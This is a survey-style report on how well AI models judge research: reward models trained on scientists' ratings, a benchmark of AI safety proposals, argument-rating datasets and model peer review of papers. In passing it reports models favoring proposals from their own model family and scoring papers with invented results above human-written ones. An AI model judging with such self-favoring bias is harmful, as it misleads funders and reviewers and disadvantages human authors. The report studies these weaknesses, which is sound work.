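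Bao and colleagues suggest that a judge and a generator trained on similar text may share assumptions about what a good idea looks like, so the judge gives high scores to ideas that fit them. Rewriting every proposal in one style, as Si and colleagues did, removes clues in the prose but leaves the content unchanged. Choosing another judge may help more. In *IdeaScientist*, Claude 4.8 favored proposals from systems in its own model family, while Qwen3.6-27B showed negligible bias. If a funder used a biased judge to rank human and AI proposals together, the human ones would be at a disadvantage, and a test containing only AI proposals would not reveal it.

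### A judge trained on scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues also tried training instead of prompting. They turned each scientist's ratings into pairs, with one hypothesis preferred to the other, and used them to train a reward model, a model that learns to give higher scores to whatever people prefer. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The training assumes that if two hypotheses have scores a and b, the probability that a scientist prefers the first is

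1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two proposals with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a proposal that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the scientists' choices as well as possible. Bao and colleagues added a term that pushes scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart, which directly discourages bunching.

On new pairs, a version trained on biology picked the hypothesis that the scientist preferred 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the probability of being true. A version for social science scored 64%, 62% and 67%. Existing reward models trained on people's general preferences scored between 47% and 55%. A small model improved a lot once it had the right examples, which is good evidence that training can improve on the weak results from ordinary judges.

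Bao and colleagues say that their reward models also exceed the 61% agreement between human reviewers. That is true of the biology and social science versions, but a single model trained on all four fields reached only 57% for feasibility in biology and 59% in chemistry. The comparison is also loose, because the 61% comes from reviewers of finished papers at 46 conferences, while the reward models predicted how one scientist would rank several hypotheses about that scientist's own research. Ranking hypotheses could be easier or harder than judging papers. In a fair test, two scientists would rank the same hypotheses to see whether the model matched each of them better than they matched each other.

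The scientists' preferences may not reflect quality alone. They knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and they rated ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Training on one quality also didn't carry over to the others. A version trained only on novelty scored between 41% and 49% on feasibility, slightly worse than chance, so a model trained to recognize original ideas may not help find ones that will work.

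## Can models judge AI safety research proposals?

The best model tested so far agrees with experts about AI safety proposals less often than other experts do. Baig and colleagues gave 19 models 92 pairs of proposals, and the top scorer, Claude Fable 5, picked the one that an experienced safety researcher preferred 60% of the time. They estimate that another researcher would agree with that preference 77% of the time. But the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals with a partner, and the test is too small to show which model is best.

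### Building the test

The project started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have motivated it. In one question, a researcher says safeguards keep passing their tests but fail against new attacks once the system is in use, and asks what research would help. The team removed questions that were vague or gave away the original idea and added some of their own, for a total of 45.

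For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 rough proposals in batches of four. A model grader kept the best of each batch, and an AI agent then chose three of the remaining 20, favoring those that resembled the human-written proposals. After some polishing, this gave 135 proposals of roughly 250 words each.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Four of them scored the three proposals for each question from 1 (typical model output) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They spent about 18 minutes working alone on each question and 12 minutes discussing it, or ten minutes per proposal. Nearly three quarters of the scores were a 2 or a 3.

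Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, who had not heard the same conversation.

| Preferences compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, any confidence | 53% | 49% |
| Same question, strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| Same question, strong confidence, scores at least 2 points apart | 46% | 83% |
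| Different questions, strong confidence, scores at least 2 points apart | 59% | 79% |

Working alone, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. After discussion, agreement on all preferences fell to 49%. Agreement on preferences held with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%, but that rise could be luck, because each figure comes from only about 60 to 70 comparisons.

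Still, there is some reason to think that the discussions helped. Simply averaging the solo scores of two discussion partners produced 57% agreement, so the later improvement probably came from something people said to each other. The recordings suggest what that was. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize (23%)
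- different weights on importance, tractability and novelty (21%)
- one researcher misreading the proposal (17%)
- one researcher not knowing about earlier work (9%)
- text that confused both researchers (6%)
- uncertainty about how far a proposal answered the question (5%)
- other reasons (19%)

Experts may disagree about a proposal because its quality is hard to see or because they want different things. Only about a fifth of these disagreements were clearly about what people valued. In one, a researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty and was "just executing the prompt", and they agreed to disagree. More than half came from misreading, confusing text, missing knowledge or different expectations, which a second look, a literature search or an experiment could in principle settle. The sorting depends on how accurately Fable 5 read the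 transcripts, but it suggests that a model could become a better judge of safety proposals without just getting better at guessing other people's preferences.

### Where the 77% comes from

To get pairs with a clear winner, Baig and colleagues kept only those in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which cut the test to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74.

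Human performance is hard to measure on the different-question pairs because often nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher, so the two scores often came from different people. Excluding ties, this matched the original preference 77% of the time across 85 pairs. They also report a more conventional measure, which uses only the pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals. It gives 83%, but covers just 50 pairs.

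The estimate is also fairly uncertain in the other direction. To apply the cap, the team had to choose which pairs to drop, and random choices at the main step would have put human agreement anywhere from 70% to 82%. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and without them agreement falls to about 70%. By the noisy-rater formula, 77% agreement would mean that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match a researcher's choices only about 87% of the time.

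The filters use only the first researcher's scores and confidence, so they don't guarantee that the other researchers will agree. But they do limit the test to cases that are easy, at least by human standards. They also make the test depend heavily on two of the ten researchers, who supplied 65 of the 92 preferences, mostly because they more often reported strong confidence and gave widely spaced scores.

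### How the models did

Each model saw two proposals and the guidelines the researchers had used, then estimated the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. The main results use the highest available setting for reasoning effort, which is the amount of text a model may produce while thinking before it answers. They average over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the motivating questions.

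Fable 5 scored 60%, Kimi K3 59% and Grok 4.5 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were near the top on general tests of AI agents at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%, and the average was 52%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and Fable 5 judged only one more pair correctly than Kimi K3. If 19 people had answered by tossing coins, there would have been about an even chance that at least one scored 60%.

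Fable 5 is probably slightly better than chance. It scored 62% on the 52 pairs that don't involve the four most common proposals, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had beaten Opus 5, dropped from 56% to 40%. But even on the clearest cases, the 63 pairs where most of the outside comparisons agreed with the original preference, Fable 5 was right only 64% of the time.

The models' ranking changed with the question they were asked, so these scores are a poor basis for choosing an assistant. When Baig and colleagues asked for each model's own opinion instead of a prediction about one researcher, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%, and Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

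More reasoning helped Fable 5, which improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. When it scored one proposal at a time, more reasoning also helped, raising its result from 46% to 58%. No other model gained in both setups. A 12-point gain is about 11 pairs, and both setups use the same pairs, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The rating guidelines made a large difference to some models. Fable 5 scored 60% with them and 46% without, and Opus 4.8 scored 55% with them and 40% without. Adding examples of the researchers' scores and comments had mixed effects. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. In their explanations, the models often used the examples to work out which techniques a given researcher liked. One described a researcher as a cautious scorer who marks down work based on synthetic data. Learning a researcher's preferences could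 easily raise a model's score on this test, where two people supplied most of the preferences, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether a new proposal is good.

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed Fable 5's probabilities by only 4 points on average, but changed some models' by as much as 25. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower (a correlation of -0.46 across the 19 models), even though averaging over both orders should have canceled any constant preference for the first or second proposal. Order may affect a model's answer more when the model has trouble telling which proposal is better.

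Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' choices and almost none with the models' own choices.

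The models' novelty ratings apparently captured something that mattered to the researchers, but their verdicts didn't make use of it. If the novelty ratings are roughly bell-shaped, picking whichever proposal Opus 4.8 rated more novel would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 55% for its actual verdicts. The models showed the same weakness in the soundness test, where they identified flaws in a plan and then approved it anyway. The novelty result comes from looking back over the same 92 pairs, which four proposals heavily influence, so someone should check it on new proposals before relying on it.

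The newest model in the test came out on July 24, 2026. Nobody appears to have published scores for later models such as Claude Fable 5.1, which *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* rates as clearly the most capable public model at its release, so the 60% figure may be out of date.

### The pull of the question

Models did especially badly when both proposals answered the same question. The guidelines stated that every proposal answered its question well enough, so the researchers should judge the idea itself. The models received the same guidelines but still favored the proposal that fit the question more closely. Fable 5 judged that 42% of five leading models' explanations for same-question pairs relied mainly on fit to the question, compared with 5% for other pairs.

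Fable 5 got 60% of all 92 pairs right, or about 55, and 69% of the 74 different-question pairs, or about 51. That leaves about four correct answers among the 18 same-question pairs, or roughly 23%. But the paper's own breakdown gives higher scores on those pairs, 31% when Fable 5 could see the question and 47% when it couldn't.

The figures don't match because the 69% comes only from the version with the questions shown, while the 60% combines both versions. Keeping the versions apart resolves it (the last column is calculated from the other two):

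| Fable 5 | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) | All 92 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question shown | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Question hidden | 61% | 47% | 58% |

The two overall figures average 60%. Hiding the question lowered Fable 5's overall score on this test, because the model judged about three more same-question pairs correctly but about six fewer of the others.

Across the five models, hiding the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points on average, from 29% to 47%, and made no difference on average to the other pairs. Baig and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias towards following instructions, which seems right, since 16 of the 19 models improved. But 17 points is only three pairs out of 18, and 47% is still no better than guessing, so the improvement doesn't show that the models can judge the proposals well.

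Rewarding relevance led to scores below 50%, probably because the proposal closest to the question is often the most obvious one and the researchers tended to prefer novelty. Someone who brings a real problem to an assistant may reasonably want the closer answer. The failure matters more when the question is just a starting point and the person wants to know which project is worth four months of work.

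### Objections to the comparison

The most serious objection is that the researchers had a discussion and the models did not. Before any discussion, under the same filters, researchers agreed 59% of the time on different-question pairs and 46% on same-question pairs. The filters used the earlier scores here, so they selected different sets of pairs, but the figures are very close to Fable 5's. On this evidence, the best model may be about as good as a researcher working alone.

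The team accepts that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. They left out this qualification because each preference reflected less than an hour's work by two people. They also argue that a good reasoning model should gain more from thinking longer than from acting out a conversation with itself, so the fair way to give it more resources is to raise its reasoning effort. This answers only part of the objection, because two people bring different knowledge to a discussion and one can point out what the other has misread. Having two different models argue and then revise their answers would be an inexpensive way to find out whether models do worse because they lack discussion or because they lack judgment.

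Ten minutes is very little time to decide whether a four-month project is worthwhile, and the models couldn't search the literature. Since 9% of the researchers' disagreements came from not knowing earlier work, a search tool might have helped both the researchers and the models. Baig and colleagues also had researchers quickly compare human-written proposals with model-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind was preferred about half the time, but the reviewers also agreed with each other only about half the time. The team concluded that the reviewers would have needed more time and a discussion to give useful answers.

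All the proposals in the test also came from one model. This keeps judges from favoring machine-written ideas over human ones, but the way the proposals were screened may make the models look worse than they are. A model grader had already picked the best of every four drafts, and models made most of the later selections too. If the grader threw out the plans that a model can recognize as poor, the remaining differences were mostly ones that models find hard to see. Human reviewers had not done the same screening, so flaws that they easily notice could still be present. A test that included the discarded drafts might well show a smaller gap between models and human reviewers.

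There is a little evidence on how model-written proposals compare with human ones. In December 2025, the team entered two proposals, picked by hand from 40 that an earlier system had written, into the first round of selection for the same fellowship without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are too few to settle much, but the result fits the idea that models can write an average safety proposal if a person selects from their output.

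Some critics object to building the test at all because an AI company could use it to train models with better research taste in general, which would speed up work on making AI more powerful as well as on making it safe. The team replies that companies will build tests of research taste for problems with a clear score anyway, so a test of safety questions that lack a clear score should help safety more. They also doubt that training for one such test carries over easily to others, since models would probably be much stronger already if it did. They concede that a large collection of these tests could help companies find training methods that do carry over, and that capabilities researchers could copy their way of collecting preferences.

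If better scores don't carry over to capabilities research, though, they may not carry over to other safety research either. The stronger argument for such tests comes from *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), which points out that AI companies already use benchmarks to automate capabilities research, and argues that safety researchers need more of their own if AI is to improve at safety work as quickly. But most of the tasks frmsaul has in mind have a numerical score, and people would still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

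Models are already good at safety work whose results can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods that reduced ten measurable problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results. The agents could see from benchmark scores which attempts had worked, so they could do well without being able to pick the best idea in advance.

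### Judging arguments

Much safety research depends on arguments, for example about how a future system might behave, because there is no experiment that would settle the question. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can judge such arguments. They reasoned that experts who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can often still agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on AI safety, philosophy, politics and other subjects, and rated each critique on criteria such as whether it was correct and how central a point it attacked.

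One text claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise only reports a belief. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

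Newer and larger models generally did better. On a measure of ranking errors that gives more weight to bigger mistakes, GPT-5 scored 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Turning on a model's extended reasoning made little difference, perhaps because companies mostly train it on mathematics and programming. The scores may somewhat overstate how well the models judge critiques. Critiques written by models were usually weak, and long ones written by the researchers themselves were almost always strong, so a model could do quite well by recognizing the style.

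The collection has since grown to 1,461 arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 60% of a broader measure developed at Redwood Research with Anthropic. Another 20% tests consistency, such as by checking that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% consists of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict what the model will do, or in which the model deals with copies of itself. Fable 5 answers 98% of these correctly, compared with 40% for guessing, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

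Epoch AI's score for the arguments is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues think the best possible score is about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. That puts the ceiling for the whole index at about 91. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6, and scores had been rising steadily since late 2024.

Opus 5 was therefore the best model at this kind of reasoning in the same month that it scored 51% on safety proposals. Some of that contrast must be noise, since it scored 62% when asked for its own opinion. But the tasks also differ, because most of what a reader needs to judge the argument about Aunt Dahlia is on the page, while judging a research proposal also requires guessing how the experiment will turn out and knowing what other people have already tried. The safety researchers often disagreed about those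 things.

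## Do reviews written by models match those of human reviewers?

A finished paper gives a reviewer much more to work with than a proposal does, because it includes results. The best models now write criticisms of finished papers that scientists rate about as highly as a good human reviewer's, but their verdicts on whether to accept a paper are much weaker. On a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly predicted the conference's decision 63% to 65% of the time, only slightly more often than a formula that uses features such as the paper's length.

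### How a model reviewer works

The simplest way to have a model review a paper is to give it a single prompt containing the paper, a conference's reviewing guidelines, and a request for strengths, weaknesses and a score. The company Sakana AI built a more elaborate reviewer for its AI Scientist, a system that takes machine-learning research from first idea to finished manuscript. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. OpenAI's o4-mini reads the PDF and writes five independent reviews, each with scores and a recommendation. A model then acts as the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews, and makes the final decision.

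Averaging a model's scores over repeated reviews helps because single scores are noisy. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, score 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions three times each from the title and abstract. The reliability of a single score was only 0.42. On a set of 232 papers, averaging five runs raised the correlation with human reviewers' scores from 0.40 to 0.48.

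Newer AI reviewers are agents that can open files and search the literature. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each paper's text, figures, supplementary files and code, along with web search. They blocked the publishers' sites so the agents couldn't find the published version or its reviews. Each agent could raise at most five criticisms and had to support each one with quotations from the paper, the code or other sources.

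### Shared comments

The first large study asked whether models and people make the same comments. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, gave GPT-4 roughly the first 5,000 words of each paper and asked for a review. GPT-4 then split its own review and the human reviews into separate criticisms and matched those that made the same point. It rated each match from 5 to 10, and Liang and colleagues kept those rated 7 or higher. The overlap between reviewer A and reviewer B is

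overlap = criticisms that both made / criticisms that A made

When they compared two human reviewers, they cut the first reviewer's list of comments to the number GPT-4 had made, so that the list's length didn't distort the comparison.

| Papers | GPT-4 and one human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| 3,096 papers in Nature-family journals | 31% | 29% |
| 1,709 ICLR submissions | 39% | 35% |
| ICLR, rejected papers only | 47% | 44% |
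| ICLR, papers chosen for talks | 31% | 24% |

GPT-4's comments were specific to the paper under review. Liang and colleagues found a 31% overlap between its comments and the human reviews of the same Nature-family paper. The overlap fell to 0.4% when they compared the human reviews with GPT-4's comments on a different paper from the same journal and field.

However, matching the overlap between two humans is a low bar, since two humans share less than a third of their comments on the Nature papers. GPT-4 also tended to raise the more common criticisms. It made 11% of the criticisms that only one Nature reviewer had raised, but 32% of those that three or more had raised. The criticisms that several reviewers share may concern the most important problems or just the most obvious ones.

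Liang and colleagues also surveyed 308 researchers who had tried the system on their own papers. Of these, 57% found the feedback helpful or very helpful, and 82% found it more useful than feedback from at least some human reviewers. All 308 had volunteered, so they may have liked AI tools more than most researchers do. Some complained that the comments were vague and lacked detailed criticism of their papers' methods.

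### What experts think of the criticisms

Two reviewers can make mostly different comments and both be right, so it is more informative to ask experts about each criticism. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant, and supported by enough evidence from the reviewer. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

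| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but fewer trivial points. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance, while the other two models were about level with the best human. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's as at least as good as the best human's on 49% of papers.

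The five-criticism limit, which did not apply to human reviewers, probably helped the models. A reviewer who can make only five points can leave out the weak ones, which raises the share that are good. Kim and colleagues instead call the limit a stricter bar for AI. Based on the published counts, the best human made about five criticisms that met all three standards per paper, and GPT-5.2 made between two and three. An author who wants a short list of serious problems might prefer GPT-5.2, but the best human would find more of them.

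The experts also disagreed about significance, where the models did best. When two experts rated the same criticism, they chose the same one of three significance levels 60% of the time. The experts could probably tell which reviews came from AI, because every AI criticism had the same layout.

The scientists' comments explain some of the errors. Their most frequent complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing the details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. An expert replied that physicists at CERN keep this information inside the collaboration and that nobody expects them to publish it. Models also said that papers left out things they actually included. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the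 correction and gave the equation.

However, the models checked things that people rarely have time for, such as whether the code matched the method in the text. One expert was impressed and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more human ones, because AI reviewers repeat each other more often. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of the pairs from two humans. Together, the three models commented on 83% of the things the human reviewers had criticized, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms. About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones that no human had made, and 82% of those were correct.

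All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether a model would recognize a paper that deserved rejection.

### Finding known errors

Planting known errors in papers is a way to test AI reviewers without relying on expert opinion. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so the systems missed different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting information, which a reviewer can notice only by knowing what the paper should contain.

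*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 713 errors that models inserted into papers to undermine their main claims. The reviewer has to notice that something is wrong and locate the error. Because the errors are planted, the correct answers are known, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones scientists actually make.

Models also find many real errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested models on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, which contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in a single reading, though it may have seen retractions of older papers in its training data.

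A reviewer could catch every error by objecting to every sentence, so these tests also need to count false alarms. Litvak didn't measure them, but Kim and colleagues give a rough estimate. They used a model to apply the experts' three standards to reviews from OpenAIReview, a public tool running on Claude Opus 4.7. The tool made about 19 criticisms per paper, and the model judged around eight of them to be wrong, minor or poorly supported. Someone who pooled several tools to catch 93 errors instead of 71 would have many more such comments to sort through.

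### Do the scores agree?

Studies report very different correlations between models' scores and those of human reviewers. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 between its AI reviewer's scores and the average human score on 650 ICLR papers, and 0.48 when the same reviewer used a different underlying model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found a correlation of 0.62 for one model and -0.01 for another on the same 50 ICLR papers. The correlation also varies by conference. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), it was 0.36 for NeurIPS 2024, 0.17 for ICML 2025 (another large machine-learning conference), and about zero for a third set of papers.

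Some of this variation comes from the choice of papers. Huang and Zhou first tested GPT-4o-mini on 232 papers chosen to span the whole range of scores, and its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human average. The correlation was only 0.20 on all 11,513 submissions, most of which had middling scores. On that full set, one human reviewer's scores correlated at 0.45 with the average of the other reviewers' scores. The model was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it saw only abstracts, but its drop from 0.42 to 0.20 shows how much a sample with widely spread scores can raise a reviewer's correlation.

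Models' scores can also be inaccurate even when they correlate well with human scores. In *Review Arcade* (2026), the best model's correlation with human scores was 0.28, slightly above the 0.26 between humans. But the smallest average error of any model was 0.65 points, barely better than the 0.68 that would come from giving every paper the same score. The average error for humans was 0.25. Authors who want to know whether their paper is good enough to submit would learn very little from a score with such a large error.

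### Predicting acceptance

Yamada and colleagues report that Sakana's Automated Reviewer predicts acceptance about as well as human reviewers do. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the first version, which used GPT-4o and matched 70% of the decisions on 500 ICLR papers. For the newer version, Yamada and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers. They compare it with the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS in 2021.

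| Reviewer | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The 2025 papers appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the small drop from 69% to 66% suggests that memory helped only slightly, if at all.

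But the human committee and the Automated Reviewer made opposite mistakes, despite their equal balanced accuracy. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. With the error rates in the last row, the Automated Reviewer would have accepted about 62%. The human committee and the Automated Reviewer also judged papers from different conferences, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge, so "comparable to humans" is a loose claim.

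*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found the opposite problem. It gave an earlier version of the reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted. The reviewer rejected nine, including at least four of the accepted ones. Ten papers is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a model's threshold for acceptance depends heavily on the setup.

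A more basic objection is that accepted papers look different from rejected ones, so a model could predict decisions without judging the research. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested this on anonymized ICLR papers, half accepted and half rejected. A simple formula fitted to features such as length, vocabulary and the number of references to figures predicted 61.1% of decisions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which could read the papers, reached 63% to 65%. Konan and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable accuracy is about 80%, because human decisions are inconsistent.

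They also shrank all of a paper's pages to fit in one image, from which a model could recover only about 30% of the text. A model they had trained on past decisions still correctly predicted 66% of decisions from these images, compared with 68% from full-size pages. Much of what predicts acceptance therefore seems to be visible even when most of the text is unreadable.

A score of 64% is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood what is good about a paper. That doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 relies on appearance, and surface features can also reflect quality. For example, a paper may be long because its authors ran more experiments.

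Models do much better when a paper's scores clearly favor acceptance or rejection. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) later tested GPT-5.5 on 50 high-scoring accepted papers and 50 low-scoring rejected ones, and it got 80% right. In the test by Konan and colleagues, every model was close to chance on papers with middling scores, which are the ones a conference would most need help with. Frontier models were good at recognizing the worst papers but not the best.

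Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, found a similar pattern. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all gave higher scores to accepted ICLR papers than to rejected ones, but none distinguished the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. Human scores did, though this is partly circular because they helped decide which papers got talks. The two NeurIPS committees also barely agreed on which papers to highlight, so the models' failure may be due as much to the selection decisions as to the models themselves.

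### Does agreeing with reviewers mean judging well?

One way to check whether agreement with reviewers reflects good judgment is to see what happened to the papers later. Huang and Zhou did this with 126 of their ICLR papers, using citations over 17 months. They had GPT-4o-mini score the papers in three ways:

| Scores | Correlation with reviewers' scores | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
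| Human reviewers' average | – | 0.57 |
| Model, one paper at a time | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Model, tournament of pairs | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Model, five papers together | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The human reviewers predicted citations better than any of the model's three methods. Of those methods, the one that agreed least with the reviewers predicted citations most accurately. Its scores still correlated with citations (0.30) after Huang and Zhou accounted for the reviewers' scores, so they apparently contain information about citations that the reviewers missed. The sample is small, and the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.46.

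Part of the human reviewers' lead over the model is unfair, because they had the whole paper and the model had only the abstract. High scores also get papers accepted, and acceptance brings readers and citations. Acceptance can't be the whole explanation, since human scores still had a correlation of 0.43 with citations among accepted papers alone. Even among those papers, though, scores may have affected citations, because higher-scoring papers are more likely to be given as talks, which attract more attention than posters.

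*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found the opposite. Scores from the open model gpt-oss-120b had a correlation of 0.21 with a later measure of citations, compared with 0.14 for human scores, even though the model agreed only weakly with the reviewers. If some of the papers were already well known when OpenAI trained the model, its scores may reflect information about their success in the training data.

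Together, these studies give little support for using agreement with reviewers to measure how well a model judges research. Citations are also a poor measure of quality, but they at least provide a different measure from reviewers' opinions.

### Leniency and weak criticism of novelty

GPT-4o-mini's scores were on average 2.1 points too high on the ten-point scale. It gave a score below 6 to only 4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6. Newer models vary in how generously they score. In the study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, the most common score for a rejected paper was 4 from human reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 6 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that models were most generous to the weakest papers, which conferences most want to filter out.

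A stricter cutoff only partly fixes this. Huang and Zhou moved GPT-4o-mini's cutoff until it rejected the right share of all 11,513 submissions. The model's agreement with the reviewers rose from 0.004 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single human reviewer scored 0.34.

Models are also less likely than human reviewers to say that work isn't new. In the study by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4 commented on novelty about a tenth as often as human reviewers did, and *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that several models still overlooked novelty when listing a paper's weaknesses. When the automated reviewer SEA commented on novelty in *PRISM* (2026), it called the contribution novel 83% of the time, compared with 62% for humans. Another system, DeepReview, did so only 41% of the time, so training or prompting can make a model less likely to call work novel.

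One reason for the reluctance may be that it takes more work to show that a paper isn't novel. A reviewer has to find a specific earlier paper to do that, but can call a paper novel after a search that finds nothing similar. The same is true for human reviewers, though a specialist may already know the earlier paper.

### Favor toward model-written papers

Li and colleagues had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. GPT-5.5 scored the model-written papers significantly higher than the human-written ones, but human judges did not prefer them. The DeepSeek models had run no experiments and had made up plausible results, with improvements no larger than those in the matching human papers. GPT-5.5 also kept giving low scores to human-written papers on topics such as risk and fairness, even after several rounds of revision, although the human judges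 considered those papers valuable.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* offers some evidence against a special preference for papers written with AI. It found that fully machine-written reviews were generous both to real papers that people had written with AI help and to papers written without it. A general leniency toward weak papers could look like favoritism if the papers written with AI were weaker. The studies don't directly conflict, because a paper polished with a model is very different from one invented by a model.

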